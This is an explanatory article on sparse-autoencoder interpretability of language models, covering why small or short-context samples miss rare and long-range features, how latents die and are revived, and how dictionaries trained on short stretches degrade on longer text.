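# Rare and long-context features that interpretability sampling misses

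## How features are found, and which ones a sample cannot contain

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a model. Since 2023, much of the work on language models has used the same method. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record its internal state at each word, and use a second, much simpler network to split that state into thousands or millions of parts, hoping that each part corresponds to a concept. They have found parts for Arabic script, DNA sequences and wrong answers to number puzzles.

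The first step of the recipe limits what it can find, because a concept that the text never activates in the model cannot appear in the results. Some concepts are so rare that a sample of a few million words will probably lack them. Others depend on something the model read thousands of words earlier, so short extracts will miss them no matter how many researchers use. This gap matters especially for safety, because a model that misbehaves once in ten million conversations can still do harm when many millions of people use it.

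### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation, which usually has thousands of entries. Single entries are a poor guide to what the model represents. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

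Most later work explains such mixtures with the account in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents in its activations, whether or not anyone has found it. On this account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation at a token is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

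The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. In one toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon.

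Sparsity also affects how well features can be read back out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of two features sharing one dimension. A purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser. Rarity therefore lets a model pack many features into one layer and lets a decoder recover them, but it also makes them hard to sample.

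### The sparse autoencoder

The tool for the unpacking is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units chosen out of a very large set. Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models in the autumn of 2023, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a list *z* with one number for each unit:

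z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder then adds up one direction per active unit, each scaled by its entry in *z*:

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the directions. The units are called latents, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the sampled tokens:

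loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, scaled by λ, that pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few latents. Both groups hold the directions to a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers in *z*.

The penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest latents at each token and sets the others to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With this design they trained 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. The Qwen Team at Alibaba still used this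 method in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which released SAEs for every layer of seven of the team's models. The dictionaries have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at any token.

Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may not match anything the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. The concern here is the opposite mismatch, in which the model has a feature but no latent exists for it. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a feature active on one token in ten million contributes almost nothing to it, and a feature absent from the training text contributes nothing.

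### From a corpus to a list of labels

An SAE is one stage in a longer pipeline, and text passes through a narrow opening at several points along it.

Researchers first choose a corpus. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a public text collection on which they had also trained the model under study, while the Qwen Team drew on its own pretraining data. Researchers then cut the corpus into stretches. The number of tokens in a stretch is the context length, and the model processes each stretch without access to the one before. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens in all their experiments. Short stretches remain common. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of features that last over time, used 256 tokens in its main runs.

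Next, the researchers run the model on the stretches and store its activations. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million contexts, kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed material from many sources. They trained the SAE on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion activations.

Interpreting the latents after training requires a second pass over text. Researchers record where each latent fires and collect its top-activating examples, the sampled texts on which it fires most strongly. A language model reads these examples and writes a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the latent's label. Cunningham and colleagues then had the language model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the latent would fire on other samples, and used the correlation between predicted and actual activations as a score. The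 language model sees very little text when it writes a label. Bricken and colleagues gave it up to 49 examples per latent, some of them random or weakly activating, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, gave it the top 25.

There are therefore two samples, and gaps in them have different effects. If the training sample lacks a feature, the dictionary will have no latent trained to represent it. If the training sample contained the feature but the second sample does not, the latent exists and works, but its examples are missing or misleading. *From Input to Output* (2026) documents a case of the second kind. It describes a test of one latent in which candidate tokens were inserted into six short templates. The token "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP, ranked first in five templates and second in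 the sixth. None of the examples shown for that latent on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, contained the token. It may well occur in the underlying corpus, as the paper notes, but it was absent from the examples that a person or a language model would have used to write the label.

### The chance that a sample lacks a feature

How likely is such a gap? Let *p* be the feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. A single random token lacks the feature with probability 1 − p. If the tokens in a sample are independent of one another, all *n* of them lack it with probability

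(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

where the approximation holds for small *p*. The product *np* is the number of times one would expect to see the feature. To be 95 percent sure of seeing it at least once, *np* must be about 3, so a feature at one token in a million calls for three million tokens.

Neuronpedia has a dashboard, a page of summary information, for each latent of an SAE that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The configuration shown for one of these latents is 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, taken from a collection of chatbot conversations. A feature that occurs on one token in a million is absent from such a sample with probability e^(−1.28), about 0.28. For a feature that occurs on one token in ten million, the probability is e^(−0.128), about 0.88.

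A labeller may also need more than one example of a feature. If it needs 25, it can expect to find them in this sample only for latents that fire on at least one token in about 50,000. Many latents fire less often. Bricken and colleagues report that latents in their small model typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

The same formula applies to the training sample. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use it to separate the number of different activations an SAE trains on from the number of training steps it takes. Because storage is expensive, they tried keeping a smaller set of activations and replaying it many times. Replay gives the SAE more chances to fit a feature already in the set, but it cannot introduce one that is missing. For a dictionary of about 32,000 latents and a training budget of 1.28 billion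 tokens, they found that reconstruction stopped improving noticeably once the set held between 40 and 80 million activations.

They advise storing the smallest set that reaches this plateau. That seems sound for common features, but the plateau is weak evidence for rare ones, because reconstruction was measured on a million held-out tokens, and a million independent tokens have a 37 percent chance of lacking a feature that fires once in a million. By the formula, 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost certainly include a feature that fires on one token in a hundred million, while a set of 40 million would miss it about two times in three. The reconstruction scores would hardly differ. Even a feature that is present in the sample can fail to get a latent, so how frequency interacts with dictionary size is a separate question.

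### Why documents can matter more than tokens

Koriagin and colleagues point out that activations from running text are correlated, so the formula gives no guarantee. Because of this correlation, a feature is more likely to be missing from a sample than you would expect from the token count.

A name or topical word is much more likely to appear in a document that has already used it. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this by splitting some 78,000 Associated Press stories from 1990 into first and second halves. The word "hostages" appeared in the second half of about 1.5 percent of all the stories, but in the second half of 56 percent of those that had used it in the first. The name "Noriega" appeared in roughly 0.6 percent of stories, but a story that mentioned it once had about a three in four chance of mentioning it again. If mentions were independent, that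 chance would have stayed near 0.6 percent. Church counted words, but a latent that responds to a name or a topic must fire in much the same clusters.

Clustering makes a rare feature more likely to be missing from a sample. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million, and whenever it appears in a 128-token prompt it is active on 64 of the tokens. It then appears in only one prompt in 500,000, so a sample of 10,000 prompts contains no example of it with probability 0.98. The independent-token formula gave 0.28 for the same firing rate. The expected number of active tokens is the same in both cases, but with clustering those tokens are concentrated in the 2 percent of samples that include such a prompt.

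For features like this, sample size should be counted in documents. If a feature is tied to one document in 100,000, the chance that a sample of 10,000 documents lacks it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, no matter how many tokens each document supplies. Cunningham and colleagues used a sample this small in one of their experiments, training dictionaries on the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, about 7 million activations. With 7 million independent tokens, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million feature would be less than 0.1%, but with 10,000 documents the chance of missing the one-in-100,000 document is still about 90%.

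Dashboards now draw on more text than the earliest ones did. Neuronpedia's configurations include 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens for an early set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2B, 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens from the Pile for Gemma 3 27B, and 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from chat data for the instruction-tuned version of that model. The table gives the results of the two formulas for each configuration, assuming every prompt comes from a different document.

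| Model on the dashboard | Total tokens | Chance of missing a feature at 1 token in 10 million | Chance of missing a feature at 1 token in 100 million | Chance of missing a feature tied to 1 document in 100,000 | Most earlier tokens any token can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 million | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 127 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.1 million | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 127 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 101 million | below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 255 |
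| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 122 million | below 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 511 |

Of the samples in the last two rows, the chat sample is better for finding a feature scattered at random through text because it has more tokens. The Pile sample is less likely to miss a feature confined to a few documents because it has more prompts.

Taking only a few tokens from each of many contexts is a sensible response. For their visualisations, Bricken and colleagues sampled 100 million tokens but took only ten from any one context, so the sample covered about ten million contexts. They also list taking too many tokens per context among the conditions that leave more latents dead, meaning that they never fire. Even so, they expected many features of large models to be so rare that finding them would require training the SAE on a substantial fraction of the model's own training corpus.

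### Features that no number of short samples contains

A larger sample would eventually catch the features discussed so far, but it cannot catch features that depend on text further back than the sampled stretches reach. A language model computes the activation at a token from that token and the ones before it in the same stretch, so even the last token in a 128-token stretch is influenced by only 127 earlier ones. Suppose a feature becomes active only in response to something 1,000 tokens earlier. It may fire quite often in ordinary use, but its firing rate in a sample of 128-token stretches is zero. The probability of missing it is therefore (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for every sample size *n*.

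A distant-evidence feature fires at one place because of something much earlier in the context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the mechanism, a latent that fires on the second occurrence of a token that was followed by "board" the first time. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the later "black", and the model becomes more likely to continue with "board". Without the earlier passage, this "black" can't be distinguished from any other.

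This latent also fires when the two occurrences are a few words apart, so a short sample can show that it exists, but not whether it still works across 1,000 tokens. Short samples are most likely to miss features that have no short-range form. An example would be a feature that fires, deep into a long task, when the command the model is about to run contradicts an instruction on the first page.

Passage-level features, such as topic, tone and persona, hold over many tokens. They are easily confused with long-context features because both have to do with long text. Der and colleagues examined a chatbot's statement that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). An ordinary SAE, which treats each token separately, yielded latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the answer being wrong. An SAE they trained on the average activation of whole replies did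 yield latents for incorrect answers. The text was a single sentence, so context length was not the problem. Der and colleagues attribute the ordinary SAE's failure to its training objective, which does nothing to separate properties of the whole reply from details of individual tokens. Ordinary SAEs do pick up some passage-level features, however. For instance, Kissane and colleagues found latents for text about pets.

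Finding a rare feature requires more text from more documents, while finding a feature that depends on distant evidence requires longer stretches of text. For a passage-level feature, the SAE's input may have to change. With a fixed token budget, longer stretches mean fewer documents. The 1.28 million tokens behind the Llama dashboard could be 10,000 stretches of 128 tokens or 128 stretches of 10,000. The long stretches can include evidence from 1,000 tokens back, but a feature tied to one document in 1,000 has a 0.88 probability of being missing from 128 documents. The 10,000 short stretches would almost certainly include it. Keeping only a few tokens from each long document saves storage, but the model still has to process all the text before them.

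## Latents that never fire or almost never fire

If a language model has many rare features, a good dictionary should contain many latents that rarely fire. The first large dictionaries did, but most of these latents seemed to represent nothing. Researchers have since learned a good deal about where such latents come from and how to avoid them. However, they usually classify a latent as useless if it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, which can also be true of a working latent for a rare feature.

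### A cluster of nearly silent latents

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing rates of all the latents in each of their dictionaries on a logarithmic scale. Many of the histograms had two peaks. In one example the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one token in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents informally and found almost all of those around the first peak interpretable, but almost none of those around the second. They named the second group the "ultralow density cluster".

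In small experiments, a gap in firing rate often separated the nearly silent latents from the rest. With many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups overlapped, but Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also using each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. They concluded that the nearly silent cluster was probably an artefact of training. They did not dismiss all rare latents, though. As they widened the dictionaries, they kept finding more latents and rarer ones, which suggested that even their one-layer model had features they had not yet found.

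Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was not on the team, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with the paper. None of his latents was dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and on one input 95 percent of them fired together. They probably did not represent separate rare features, because many unrelated rare concepts would not all appear at the same token. The same direction appeared when he retrained from a different random start, which suggested that it reflected something real in the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster of rarely firing latents formed along a new one.

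Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues did their work, proposed an explanation in the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, its series of informal research notes. A few of the language model's neurons are only weakly active on any text. Almost every latent puts some encoder weight on these neurons, but the nearly silent latents put almost no weight on anything else. Anthropic hypothesized that training never gave these latents a useful decoder direction, so they made the loss worse whenever they fired, and training pushed all their weights towards zero except those on the weakly active neurons. The SAE subtracts the offset *b* from every activation before encoding it, so these neurons supply nearly the same non-zero input at every token, and weights on them can work like an extra negative offset that keeps the latent from firing.

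This explains both of Nanda's observations. The direction is reproducible because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model, but the latents that share this direction do not represent a concept. Finding the same latent in two training runs is therefore not enough to show that it corresponds to a feature.

### How a latent dies

If a latent's direction does not yet match anything in the activations, it adds an unhelpful vector to the reconstruction when it fires, so the error term in the loss pushes its activation down. The sparsity penalty also pushes it down. After enough of these updates, the encoder computes a negative value for the latent on every token, and ReLU replaces that value with zero.

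The latent now contributes nothing to the reconstruction and incurs no penalty. Because ReLU is flat below zero, a small change to the latent's own weights would not change the loss. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, is therefore zero for those weights, so training leaves them unchanged. The latent can fire again only if something else changes, such as the offset *b* that all latents share.

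A latent in a TopK dictionary can also be dead even if it has a positive value on some tokens. If that value is never among the *k* largest, the encoder always sets it to zero.

A latent for a rare feature receives a useful gradient only when the feature appears, so it goes without one for most of training. In the 8 billion tokens that Bricken and colleagues used, a feature present at one token in a thousand appears about 8 million times, while one present at one token in 10 million appears about 800 times.

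### Resampling and auxiliary losses

The earliest remedy was to give dead latents new weights. At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens at their batch size. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They scaled the drawn activation to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the encoder the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the latent would at first fire only weakly and on similar inputs.

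This procedure, called resampling, worked better than leaving the latents dead or giving them new random weights. It places new latents where the reconstruction is poor, which should favour features that the dictionary lacks. But the new latents can come only from activations in a small sample. By the sampling formula, a sample of 819,200 independent tokens has a 92 percent chance of missing a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, and all four samples together have a 72 percent chance of missing it.

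The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced a replacement called ghost grads, which supplies a gradient to latents that would otherwise have none. The SAE first reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving some error. A second pass uses only the dead latents and replaces ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive everywhere and never flat. Training scales the output of this second pass to half the length of the error and adds a loss term that penalizes the mismatch between the two. This moves dead latents towards directions that the live ones fail to reconstruct. On small models, the method left few dead latents and often none, but it roughly doubled the computation required.

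In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug that had applied ghost grads to every latent at the start of training, and found that the bug had lowered the loss. In initial experiments on larger models, ghost grads also made little difference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to training, several earlier interventions no longer brought a meaningful improvement. By the April issue, the team had dropped both resampling and ghost grads. Its new recipe started each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and phased in the sparsity penalty over the first 5 percent of training. It also let the decoder vectors vary in length and adjusted the penalty to match. At the end of training, fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead, meaning they had not fired on any of 10 million samples.

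Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the leftover error. Without any remedy, up to 90 percent of the latents died in their experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Like Anthropic, they started the encoder and decoder with matching directions. They also added an auxiliary loss, known as AuxK, which works on latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, produce an estimate ê of that error. Training then minimises

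loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is typically 1/32. The extra term adds only about 10 percent to the cost. In their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, 7 percent were dead.

Suppose a latent responds correctly to a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens. Gaps of more than 10 million tokens between occurrences are common, and during each one AuxK treats the latent as dead and trains it to reconstruct errors on the current text. The latent may drift away from its feature before the next example arrives. Gao and colleagues note that one firing in 10 million tokens is therefore, in a sense, the lowest firing rate their method allows, although the small α may permit lower ones. They did not see a separate cluster of nearly silent latents, which suggests that few latents are wasted. But because AuxK acts on silent latents, the absence of such a cluster does not show that the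 model has no features that rare.

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a method with no cutoff. It applies a very small penalty to every latent whenever that latent fails to fire, so a silent latent always has some gradient pushing it to fire. Anthropic also sets the initial encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation. In a dictionary of one million latents, each would start by firing on about 1 percent of tokens. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises throughout training, which gives latents time to acquire useful directions before the pressure to be silent becomes strong. Anthropic bases the size of the penalty for not firing on the typical firing rate, so a latent that fires much less often than is typical gets a relatively stronger push to fire.

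More recently, *Aligned Training* (2026) restricts the weights during training so that latents do not permanently stop firing. About 20 percent of latents were dead in standard ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 latents trained on two small language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With the restriction, almost none were, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

### The dead latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

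*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports on three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It counts a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. About 2 percent of the latents were dead in the dictionary of 1 million, 35 percent in the dictionary of 4 million and 65 percent in the dictionary of 34 million.

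The larger dictionaries had more live latents, with about 2.7 million in the middle one and 12 million in the largest, compared with 1 million in the smallest. But the largest dictionary had 29 million more latents than the middle one, and the number of live latents grew by less than a third of that. Templeton and colleagues used the recipe from the April 2024 notes, for which Anthropic had reported under 1 percent dead latents a month earlier. A recipe that works on small models may therefore not work as well on a larger one.

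Some of these latents may work correctly and still count as dead. If a latent detects its feature perfectly and the feature occurs at one token in 10 million, the expected number of occurrences in the sample is one. The chance that the feature never occurs in the sample, so that the latent counts as dead, is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. For a feature that occurs at one token in 100 million, the chance is 90 percent.

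The 65 percent may therefore include some working latents for very rare features, but the sample of 10 million tokens cannot show how many. If tokens were independent, a sample of 100 million would activate practically every latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens, and the latents that stayed silent would either fire less often than that or be dead.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

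The explanations so far concern what happens during training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, May 2026) showed that many latents are already dead before the first update. Simon, Adams and Zou wanted to explain why, with identical settings, almost no latents died in an SAE trained on GPT-2, while 72 percent died in one trained on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure.

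The cause is a few entries in the activation that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that entry always fires, because it receives about +10 from the entry every time, which outweighs the other entries' contributions, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives about −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to the input's content.

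In general, let μ be the average activation and **w** the encoder direction of a latent. With the offsets still at zero, the value of the latent before ReLU is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Only the second part depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between the two parts by outlier severity, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the mean activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. γ is below 1 in their GPT-2 example and about 15 in AlphaFold3.

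For randomly chosen encoder directions, both parts have approximately normal distributions. A latent is dead if its constant part is so negative that even the largest varying part in a sample of *N* inputs cannot lift it above zero. The predicted share of such latents is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is the number of standard deviations that the largest of *N* values typically reaches. For 100,000 inputs C is about 4.26. At γ = 1 the formula gives almost no dead latents, at γ = 5 it gives 20 percent, and as γ grows further the share approaches 50 percent, because about half of the random directions point away from the mean. In a TopK dictionary the share can go much higher, since the same few latents can win a place at every token. With 8,192 latents of which 64 are active at a time, it approaches 99.2 percent.

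The predicted share of dead latents also depends on the sample size. With 10 million inputs instead of 100,000, C rises to about 5.2, and at γ = 5 the share falls from 20 to 15 percent, because some latents fire only on unusually extreme inputs and a larger sample contains more of those. Simon and colleagues found that the formula slightly overestimated the number of dead latents in real models whose activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, because occasional extreme inputs activated some of the latents predicted to be dead.

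They tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. Outlier severity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that were never among the top *k*, and of 0.82 with the share whose value was never positive. When they set γ directly in artificial activations, the rank correlation was perfect, which supports a causal interpretation.

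Training can fix the problem, but slowly. A latent with a permanently negative value has no gradient of its own, so it can recover only as the shared offset *b* moves towards the mean. In the artificial data with γ at 30 or above, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after two million steps. When Simon and colleagues froze *b*, the latents with negative values never recovered. AuxK mainly prevents more latents from dying. It does not solve this problem, because it also applies ReLU and so gives no gradient to a latent whose value is negative.

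A simpler solution is to subtract the mean from the activations, or equivalently to start *b* at their centre. At the start of training, this cut the share of dead latents from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3 and from 83 percent to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model. On ESM3, it also let an SAE with 2,048 latents capture 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no subtraction captured 73. The genome model Evo1 was an exception, with 58 percent of latents still dead after training. Its activations vary almost entirely along four directions, so most latents have little to respond to even after the mean is subtracted. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions removed the remaining dead latents.

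This account probably explains only some of the dead latents in large language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on all the language models they tried, but those models were small by current standards and did not include Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues used a recipe that starts the offsets at zero, so an uncentred mean may have caused some of their dead latents. But their three dictionaries were trained on the same layer of the same model, and the formula for ReLU encoders does not depend on dictionary size and never gives more than 50 percent dead latents. Much of the rise from 2 to 65 percent must therefore have come from what happened during training.

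### Four cases that the word "dead" confuses

A count of dead latents mixes together latents that have nothing to detect, latents that are not fully trained, and latents whose features are merely rare. It also omits features that have no latent. Recent work still confuses these cases. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a dead feature as one that never or extremely rarely activates, and suggests a firing rate of 0.01 percent as a possible cutoff, though it says the threshold should vary with the setting. In the histogram from Bricken and colleagues, that cutoff would discard both the artefacts at one token in 10 million and the peak at one in 100,000, where almost all the latents were interpretable.

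Even stricter rules differ so much that percentages of dead latents from different papers are not comparable. The table shows how often each rule would misclassify a working latent as dead if tokens were independent. The true rates are likely higher because occurrences cluster in documents.

| Rule | Silent over | Chance of calling a latent dead if it fires at 1 token in 1 million | Chance if it fires at 1 token in 10 million |
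|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, final evaluation | 100,000 examples | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Anthropic, ghost grads | 2 million tokens | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | below 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Bricken and colleagues, resampling | 102 million tokens | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Simon and colleagues chose their small sample because the share of latents counted as dead stopped falling at around 100,000 examples. A sample of that size is reasonable for comparing models in which most latents are dead, but it is too small to distinguish a dead latent from one that fires once in 10 million tokens.

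A wasted latent detects no feature, and either never fires or fires on unrelated texts. Researchers can identify one from its weights without running more text, as Bricken and colleagues did using the encoder offset and the dot product. Two other signs are that it fires on the same tokens as many other nearly silent latents, and that its firing rate keeps falling as training continues. Bricken and colleagues found that with longer training, more latents in the ultralow density cluster stopped firing completely.

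An undertrained latent may come to represent a feature if it gets more useful updates. Saving the SAE at several points during training makes it possible to check whether the latent's direction and examples are still changing. Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they resumed training an SAE that had stopped before convergence and gradually lowered the learning rate. They also lacked the computing power to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so some of the 7 percent of its latents that were dead may have been undertrained.

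A latent for a rare feature should fire at a low but stable rate, on texts that share a recognisable concept. Confirming this takes a lot of text. If the latent fires on one token in 10 million, collecting ten examples requires about 100 million tokens. It takes less computation to guess the concept, write text that contains it and check whether the latent fires. The decoder weights can help with the guess. Bricken and colleagues used them to calculate which output tokens each latent makes more likely, and for their Arabic-script latent these were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. The calculation does not require the latent to fire, although it is more reliable in a one-layer model like theirs than in a deep one.

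Counting dead latents does not reveal which features have no latent. A dictionary can lack a latent for a feature even when all its latents fire, and the number of live latents is only an upper limit on how many features have their own. Some of these gaps are due to chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Latents that appeared in several SAEs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good explanations. Any single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable concepts that were in the training text. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical analysis, gives another reason for gaps. Under its assumptions about how features overlap, an SAE recovers a feature that shares dimensions with many others at less than its true strength,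 and in severe cases hardly recovers it at all.

To detect a missing feature, researchers have to start from the concept rather than the latents. Gao and colleagues collected 61 sets of texts labelled for properties such as sentiment or language, and for each property looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. If a simple classifier trained on the full activation predicts the label well and no latent does, the model represents the property but the dictionary has no latent for it. This method works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can find examples of.

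Artificial data removes that restriction, because the experimenter knows every feature in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from about 16,000 features and matches each latent to the feature it fits best, so researchers can count wasted latents and missing features separately. So far it provides little evidence about very rare features, because the lowest base firing rate in its standard version is one in 2,000, which is 5,000 times as high as one in 10 million.

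## Dictionaries trained on short stretches of text

A dictionary can have no dead latents and still work only on short text. Researchers usually train dictionaries on stretches of 64 to about 2,000 tokens, while the language model may process a whole book at once. In an early test on GPT-2, dictionaries failed badly on text longer than the stretches they were trained on. A later test on a Llama model showed a much milder effect, and comparing the two tests helps identify the cause.

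### GPT-2 after token 128

In early 2024 Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom tested dictionaries that Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents and covering one layer of the model. Bloom had trained them on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in stretches of 128 tokens, although GPT-2 can read 1,024. Anders and Bloom ran 100,000 tokens from the same collection through the model at a context length of 1,024 and recorded how many latents were active and how large the reconstruction error was. They also measured how much worse the model predicted the next token when they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. They averaged each measurement separately for each position in the context.

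All three measures looked normal up to position 128 and rose steeply after it. More active latents usually reduce reconstruction error, so a rise in both suggests that many of the extra latents were firing on nothing relevant. Neither a change of subject matter nor larger activations can explain the failure, because the test text came from the training collection and activations were very slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones.

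The damage was greatest in roughly the first four layers. The dictionary for layer 0, where the model has only looked up its embeddings, worked only up to the training length, while the dictionary for the last layer worked up to about 200 tokens.

Anders and Bloom also tested GPT-2 on questions with one layer's activations replaced by the dictionary's reconstructions. On 1,000 short passages from Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word, GPT-2 normally got 26.6 percent right. Reconstructing an early layer hardly lowered that score, while reconstructing a late layer lowered it considerably. The pattern reversed on 1,000 questions from the Children's Book Test, which give 20 sentences of a story before a sentence with a missing word. GPT-2 normally got 41.9 percent of these right, but it scored close to zero with an early layer reconstructed and kept about two thirds of its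 accuracy with a late layer reconstructed. The early-layer dictionaries therefore worked adequately only on the short prompts, although the two tests also use different kinds of text.

### The dispute over position embeddings

GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a different learned vector to the token embedding at each of its 1,024 positions. Bloom's dictionaries were trained on only the first 128 positions. At layer 0, the activation is only the sum of the token's embedding and the position vector. The tokens had appeared in training, so the position vectors that hadn't are the only plausible cause of the failure at that layer.

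In the discussion that followed, one reader asked whether the same cause explained the failure at every layer, and proposed testing this by adding the position vector back by hand after the dictionary reconstructs the activation. Anders thought this worth testing but doubted that it would account for the later layers. Their activations are about ten times as large as those at layer 0, so the position vector is only a small part of what the dictionary has to reconstruct. Another participant suggested a more general cause, that an encoder tuned to tell particular features apart stops filtering out noise properly when its inputs become unfamiliar.

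The size argument is weaker than it looks, because even a small unfamiliar vector can switch on latents whose values would otherwise have stayed just below zero, and there may be many of those among the 24,000. The later layers also use information about position, rather than only carrying the original vector along. Der and colleagues note that much of a token's representation has to encode its position in the context.

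### A milder result for Llama

*Llama Scope* (2024) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries were trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens. The test used the 166 documents longer than 8,192 tokens in L-Eval, a collection of long texts, and cut each one off at that length. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in reconstruction quality had levelled off by the end of the documents.

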